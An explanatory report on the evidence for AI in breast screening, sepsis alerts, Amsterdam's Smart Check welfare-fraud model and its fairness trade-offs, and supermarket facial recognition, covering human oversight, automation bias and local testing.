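A breast cancer screening program that has two radiologists read each scan could let AI replace one of them. A person would still read every scan, and the software may catch cancers that the person misses. The drawback is more disagreement, which other radiologists would have to spend time settling.

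AI can also sort the scans by risk score, so that two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one reads the rest. This focuses human attention on the scans where cancer is more likely. However, if a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist has little reason to expect cancer.

Finally, a programme could let software clear low-risk scans with no human reading. This saves the most work, and radiologists find the fewest cancers in these scans. But if the software went wrong, nobody would be looking at them.

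### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested sorting mammograms by risk score in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes the two groups similar except in how radiologists read their scans.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. They could always see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the scan first without help and then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final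 decision.

Lång and colleagues published an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Only 7% of the scans in the AI group scored 10 and so received a second reading, but those scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers (85%) that radiologists found in that group.

### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The counts of women and cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the number of readings comes from the interim analysis.

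| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings (first 80,000 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so its main aim was to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI could save. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the researchers would have accepted up to about 2.11 per 1,000, or 35 more per 100,000. Choosing this margin was a value judgement, because the screening service saves the work and the women would bear the extra cancers.

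ratio of interval cancer rates = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed the test because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. But the data fit anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. A 12% difference could easily be chance, so ecancer's statement that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12% is too strong.

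The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall, was the same in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. The AI group also required 44% fewer readings.

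The raw counts are a reason for some caution, though. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. The next screening round would probably have caught many of the other 65, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Some of the 65 might never have caused harm. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. In the interim analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers "in situ", meaning they had not spread into nearby tissue, and the control group had 38. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the Swedish team plans to study the next screening round, which should help show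 how much the early detection benefited the women.

### Clearing scans that nobody reads

MASAI did not test clearing low-risk scans without a radiologist, but its interim figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Without a radiologist, screening would have missed those six, or 2.5% of the cancers it found in the AI group, but the centre would have avoided about two thirds of that group's readings.

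This is about one cancer per 5,000 readings, less than half the yield of an ordinary second reader. If only cancers per reading mattered, a programme short of radiologists should take them off the low-risk scans before giving up the second reader elsewhere.

However, radiologists found only six cancers among the low-risk scans because the software was working well. If a software update or a new X-ray machine shifted the scores, more cancers could get low scores, and only a reader would find them. Readers also use information that isn't in the image. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls happened because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump.

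Checking a random sample of the low-risk scans would be a weak compromise. At the trial's rate, a sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no cancer that a radiologist would find. Even if the rate tripled, the sample would still more likely than not contain none.

A programme can also use a risk score to add care. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with clear mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was over five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan. If the score is wrong, a woman has an unnecessary scan or receives the usual care, which is a much milder failure than clearing a woman who has cancer when no human has read her mammogram.

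### Other populations and other software

All the scans in MASAI came from one type of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read them using one AI system. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. Sweden screens most women every 18 months to two years, but the UK does so every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow there before the next scan.

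Even the same product changes over time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 Norwegian study, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a programme that installs the newer version will send a different set of scans to two readers than the trial did.

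MASAI also tested several changes at once. Radiologists had fewer scans to read twice, knew the risk scores and saw marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't show which of these produced the gain. The trial is little help to a programme that wants to use AI as an independent second reader. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The evidence on replacing one reader comes mostly from the UK and from studies whose teams included staff from Google, which built the system. Warren and colleagues used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second reader's decision with the software's and had 22 readers settle the cases that needed further review. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin, and the number of readings fell by 46%. But the number of cases for further review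 rose by 22% at one centre and by 142% at the other. The second centre reviewed only disagreements, so the software's frequent disagreements with the first reader increased the number of reviews much more there.

A UK trial called EDITH will test AI in live screening. It will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

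### Following a wrong suggestion

A radiologist who sees the software's score or mark may rely on it too much. This tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong is called automation bias, and it can affect anyone who checks software, including a person who approves a software agent's actions.

In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

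| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment on brain scans, found that false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but had no such effect on very experienced ones. A hospital can reasonably expect senior staff to resist bad advice better than junior staff, but still to follow it sometimes.

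The absence of a warning can mislead people too. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten UK screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. But it is directly relevant to sorting by risk score, because a cancer with a low score is read by a single radiologist, who knows that the score is low.

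The MASAI researchers knew about this bias and tried to use it. They expected a radiologist who knew a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and one who knew it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. The overall results suggest that this did no net harm during the trial, though Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on AI more once studies have shown it to be safe. The balance was different in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study in which AI support made readers 38% faster and raised their specificity by 28%, but lowered their sensitivity by 7%. That study used scans with far more cancers than normal, so its percentages don't apply to routine screening.

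Human readers can mislead each other too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. In the Swedish programme, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, so the two readings in standard double reading aren't fully independent either.

Reviewers can also trust the software too little. In the London study, the further reviews removed most of the software's false alarms and raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the reviewers also overruled 93 correct warnings, including 28 for women who later had interval cancers and 52 for women whose cancers appeared at the next screening. The reviewers often had grounds for doubt, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had not marked it correctly. Reviewers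 might have accepted some of these warnings if the marks had been more precise, so the control depends partly on how well the software explains its warnings.

In one trial, 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when they got wrong advice from a language model. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Still, the EU's requirement that overseers be able to notice their own over-reliance looks hard to meet through training alone.

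### Whether clinicians lose skill

A clinician who gets used to AI might also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients, compared with 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

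A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after that period. The inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the before and after rates were about the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

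The studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their evidence is limited, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six.

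A temporary loss would still matter in breast screening if radiologists turn out to be similar. Programmes rely on unaided reading whenever the software can't process a scan, which happened with 0.8% of women in the interim MASAI data. In the London study, the software's rules excluded 8.7% of cases, including those of women with implants. A hospital that relies on people as a fallback should therefore test them without AI from time to time, as Sánchez also proposes.

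### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published an evaluation.

A 2021 study, which Sánchez summarises, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 stays:

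- 66 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of them
- 934 patients did not have sepsis, and the model flagged 159 of them

The area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across evaluations of the first version. The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

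These figures are for the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, but that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

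The new version still raises many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient, to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms using Michigan's. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

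### What local testing catches and what a reviewer catches

Doctors reviewed the first Epic model's alerts and decided how to respond. Their reviews did not reveal how poor the model was, because each doctor saw only some of the alerts, and the patients the model missed had no alerts. Measuring the error rate requires a list of all patients, including those without an alert, and a record of who had sepsis.

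Local testing worked at London's screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran Google's system silently at 12 sites, without its results affecting any woman's care. The team had set the threshold using scans from 2016. On live scans in 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been live, radiologists could have dismissed many of the false alarms one by one, but they would have lost much of the time the AI was meant to save.

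Local testing has limits too, because it measures average performance and can't show whether the AI has read a particular woman's scan correctly. A radiologist can see that an image is blurred, compare it with her earlier mammograms or take account of a lump she has mentioned. Testing is also slow to detect missed cancers. The London team could measure recall rates in two weeks, but its 9,266 cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, and interval cancers take years to appear.

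A programme that wants to copy the Swedish design therefore has good reason to set the threshold using its own recent scans and to run the software silently before launch. After launch, it should keep a radiologist reading the low-risk scans at least until its own follow-up shows how many interval cancers had low scores. That takes about two years in Sweden and would take three in the UK, where the gap between screens is longer.

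## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the decision to stop

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The model was hard to test because a welfare office's only record of who made an error is what its own investigators decided, whereas a breast screening programme eventually learns which women had cancer. The city used most of the controls that experts recommend, tried the model on real applicants in 2023, and then dropped it.

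*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the AI systems that welfare and employment offices actually use. Smart Check is an exception because Amsterdam gave journalists the model and its code, and ran their tests on the applicant data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

### The applicants and the investigators

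About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024. The main account of the project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. It explains that a caseworker reads each application and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. These investigations may delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. A missed error can also hurt the applicant, because the city later reclaims overpayments, which leaves some people in debt.

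Applicants could ask the city not to run their data through Smart Check, but they could not opt out of being checked, and few people who need welfare can realistically choose not to apply.

They also had reasons to distrust fraud scores. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a risk model, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The number of victims is uncertain. The finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to sources in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Rotterdam had a welfare fraud model from 2017 to 2021 that discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

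### How Smart Check chose applications

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that learns how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk and adds up the results, so staff can see what produced a score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier welfare applications, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnicity. The model labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

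The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group more often. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the joint investigation, reports that more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a mix overestimates how common errors are, so it will flag too many people unless the team raises the alert threshold.

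According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis, an employee reviewed each flagged application by working through six questions, such as whether the three data points that mattered most to the score clearly suggested a problem. The employee then sent the application either to an investigator or back for normal handling, and a different employee decided on the benefit. The childcare benefits office had handled its scores worse, because its staff knew that an application was high-risk but not why. Some later said they might have searched extra carefully for evidence that confirmed the score.

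Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

### The first bias test

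The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

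The city then ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the other direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had problems, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people whose applications were fine, it did the reverse. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants therefore became weaker signs of a problem, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

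The correction dealt only with nationality. Men remained more likely to be flagged by mistake, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of such side effects. He wrote that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, and that such a bias would be hard to detect.

### Why fairness measures conflict

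Whether a model is fair depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those whose applications were fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
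| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last one, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The size of the gap against non-Dutch applicants also depended on the measure. Their false positive share was about 30% higher, and their false positive rate was about 70% higher.

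These conflicts arise when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of their applications contain errors. Suppose groups A and B each submit 100 applications, of which 40 in A and 20 in B contain errors. In each group, a model flags 75% of the applications with errors and 25% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 40 | 20 |
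| Correct flags | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong flags | 15 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 15 / 60 = 25% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | 15 / 45 = 33% | 20 / 35 = 57% |

An applicant who made no error is equally likely to be investigated in either group. But most flags in group B are wrong, so investigators there waste more time and needlessly investigate more people for each error they find.

The city could raise the alert threshold for group B until the model flagged, say, 12 people correctly and 6 wrongly. The false discovery rate would then be 33% in both groups. But the false positive rate in B would fall to 6 / 80, or 7.5%, while in A it stayed at 25%. Innocent people in group A would be over three times as likely to be investigated as innocent people in group B.

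A formula that follows from the definitions explains why:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of errors caught

If two groups have different base rates, the other three quantities can't all be equal, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never catches an error. A team could still narrow the gaps in both error rates by letting the model catch a larger share of errors in one group than in the other, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that narrowing the gap on one measure always widens it on another. The trade-off did occur in Amsterdam, where the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates and widened the gap in false discovery rates.

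Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whose errors count more. An equal false discovery rate suits investigators, because they can trust flags equally across groups. An equal false positive rate protects applicants who made no error. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups and considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. New York's hiring audits compare only the share of each group that a tool selects.

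None of the four measures counts missed errors, which is odd for a project that was supposed to prevent debt. If the model missed more errors among parents than among other applicants, more parents would have to repay money later, and the model could still pass the city's test.

The base rates are also open to doubt. The figures for the first model imply that city staff had labelled about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications in the data as having real problems. The city admitted that this labelling involved subjective interpretation. If staff were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference reflects their strictness, and no fairness measure calculated from the same labels can reveal that.

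### What the welfare recipients said

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The city presented its plan to the council in the autumn of 2021.

After two more meetings, the council advised in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also thought it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud, and saw too little transparency and democratic control in the city's use of people's data.

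The pilot's figures help show what the council meant by "disproportionate". At a fraud rate of 3%, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent, but the model flagged 408. Even if it had caught all of the fraudulent ones, almost nine in ten flagged applications would not have been fraudulent. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common and can put people in debt.

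The consultation led the team to remove age and other variables that could introduce bias. But the council had objected to the whole project, and the city treated its advice as suggestions for improving the model. The members stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted they would ever have agreed, because they feared another scandal and there was "too much emotion" in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a member and long-time advocate for women on welfare, said they had distrusted the plan from the start and wanted to know whether it would help or harm them.

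The recipients' advice was not binding, and elected politicians had little more influence. City councillors first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, years after work on it began and in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly.

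### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to Çapkurt and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city announced the model in a public register and on the application form. It also let people opt out, though nobody did. People may have trusted the model, but they may also have missed the notice or feared that opting out would look suspicious.

Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. A flag now meant that an employee could pass the application to an investigator.

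Sources disagree about how well the model selected applications. The city's final evaluation, which Çapkurt and Openresearch.amsterdam both summarise, found that it worked better than the manual process, with fewer false positives according to Openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The disagreement is difficult to settle because the model completely replaced caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no current figures for comparison. The city could have divided the applications at random, as the Swedish breast screening trial did with women, and had caseworkers select from one half.

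The direction of the bias was a surprise:

| Who did the selecting | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It was also biased against applicants with children, which the city had not checked for. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged so many applicants because the threshold was too low, which would have been easy to fix. It found the reversal in bias harder to explain.

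Chance may account for some of the gap. For illustration, suppose the pilot covered 791 men and 791 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, or 22% more women. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap of at least this size would still occur about 8% of the time. To detect a gap like this reliably, the city would have needed about 4,000 applications, two and a half times as many as it had.

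### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was ending the pilot. The project had to rule out unintended discrimination, and he concluded that the city could not do so with certainty. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Councillors backed the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

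Members of the project team wanted to continue testing. De Koning suggested about 12 more months, which would probably have supplied the 4,000 applications at the pilot's pace. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that had approved the project, criticises the alderman's standard because nobody can rule out bias with certainty. In her view, the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the kinds that matter most.

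She has a point, because if certainty was the condition, the pilot could hardly have succeeded, and the caseworkers would have failed too. A better stopping rule would have set in advance the largest acceptable gap for each group and the number of applications needed to measure it. Welfare recipients could have helped choose that gap, since it is a judgement about how much unfairness they should have to tolerate.

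Still, the city could have reasonable grounds for stopping on weak evidence. Continuing meant experimenting on poor people for another year with a model that hadn't clearly shown any benefit. Stopping a trial can reasonably require less evidence than launching a system.

### Did the controls fail?

The city's experience casts doubt on relying on bias tests. The team found a bias, corrected it and confirmed the correction on past applications, but a different bias appeared with live ones. Three reviewing bodies had approved the model, and the impact assessments had not prevented the problem either. Only the Participation Council told the city to stop before the pilot. One interpretation is that the controls mostly gave officials the confidence to continue. De Zwart said the city had used every responsible-AI tool and had still gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

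One can also see the pilot as the control that worked. No test on old data could show how the model would behave on new applicants, so the city tried it on a limited number, measured the results and stopped within months. Rotterdam used its model for four years and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also had a politician willing to write off half a million euros. Such willingness isn't guaranteed, because officials who have spent years on a project usually have strong reasons to find it promising.

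The second view seems more convincing for the pilot itself, with two reservations. The pilot harmed the people whom the model wrongly flagged during those months, and the city had gone ahead against the advice of the body that represented them. A pilot also works as a control only if somebody is prepared to act on a bad result, and the memory of the childcare scandal probably influenced the decision to stop as much as the figures did.

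### Whether the purpose was wrong

De Zwart and many of the recipients thought the testing missed the point. He doubts that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in one's life, and officials' distrust of people. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, recalled talking with a colleague about how the money could have paid for staff to contact people personally. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

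Their argument resembles a proportionality test, in which a court asks whether a measure works, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion. Lighthouse Reports' figures would have made it hard to show that Smart Check worked. Amnesty International made a similar case against all such systems when it called for a ban on government risk profiling in June 2026. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that there is strikingly little evidence that these systems work.

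Dutch courts have not gone as far as Amnesty. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it did not fairly balance public benefit against people's privacy. But the tribunal that hears welfare appeals accepts risk profiling under the general power to investigate, as long as the authority can explain to people why it checked them. Çapkurt thinks Smart Check had a legal basis, but she could not establish whether the city told applicants why they were flagged. Without that explanation, they would have had little to contest. The city already had the reasons, because the model produced them for city staff.

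The city thought it mattered what algorithms were used for. In October 2023, weeks before the pilot ended, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned using them to check parking payments and offer early help with debts.

A model meant to help people still needs controls. The national benefits office uses one to find parents who may have to repay large sums, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that colleagues who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes. The Netherlands' national auditors warned about the model's flaws in May 2025. In December 2026 the office was still using it and had not entered it in the public register. The obvious control is to limit who can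 open the notes, which a bias test would not do.

### Going back to caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to selecting applications, though the city had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

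There are some reasons to hold the model to a higher standard than caseworkers. Its bias reaches every application in the city, and an applicant may find it easier to argue with a person than with a score. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". But these reasons don't excuse failing to scrutinize the caseworkers too.

Human bias is also sometimes worse than it seemed in Amsterdam. At UWV, a national benefits agency, staff analysed 1,682 files from the fraud unit. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that in the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines. That is about 3.6 times as many fines per person as for people with Dutch surnames. Differences in what people had done might explain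 part of the gap, but UWV never did the further research its analysts recommended.

Van der Vliet was not surprised to hear that caseworkers discriminate, and said recipients had always said so. The tests the city built for Smart Check would work just as well on caseworkers' decisions, without any AI. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

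## Facial recognition in shops

Amsterdam's model scored people who had applied for welfare, and the city told them about it on the application form. A shop with facial recognition scans everyone who walks in, including children. Most of them lose a little privacy and never notice, but guards may treat a few as thieves because they look like somebody else. The shop's staff often have the most to gain, because some customers threaten or hit them.

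Four retailers used broadly similar facial recognition systems, with different regulatory outcomes. New Zealand's privacy commissioner accepted a trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island. Australia's privacy commissioner ruled against Bunnings, a hardware chain, and Kmart, a discount department store, but a tribunal later overturned the main finding against Bunnings. In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition.

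### How watchlist matching works

After an assault or a theft, shop staff add a clear picture of the suspect from the security footage to a watchlist. Software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. A camera then captures each visitor's face, and the software makes a template of it and scores its similarity to every template on the list. If any score reaches the alert threshold, the system notifies staff. If none does, a well-designed system deletes the visitor's image and template straight away.

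Facial recognition is harder in a shop than on a phone. A phone compares a face only with its owner's, but a shop's system compares each visitor's face with everyone on a watchlist, so each person staff add increases the chance of wrongly matching an innocent visitor. The system also can't flag first-time offenders who aren't on the list.

### One alert for every 130,000 scans

Foodstuffs North Island ran its trial in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The totals below come from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, and the averages are those totals divided by 25 stores and seven months.

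| | Whole trial | Average per store per month |
|---|---|---|
| Face scans | 225,972,004 | 1.3 million |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 10 |
| Matches that staff confirmed | 1,208 | 7 |
| Alerts that staff did not confirm | 534 | 3 |

scans per alert = 225,972,004 / 1,742 = about 130,000

share of alerts unconfirmed = 534 / 1,742 = 31%

The system hardly ever raised an alert, but almost a third of its alerts were unconfirmed. There was one unconfirmed alert for every 423,000 scans and one confirmed match for every 187,000. Unconfirmed alerts can be this rare and still make up a large share of all alerts because people on the watchlist so rarely walk in.

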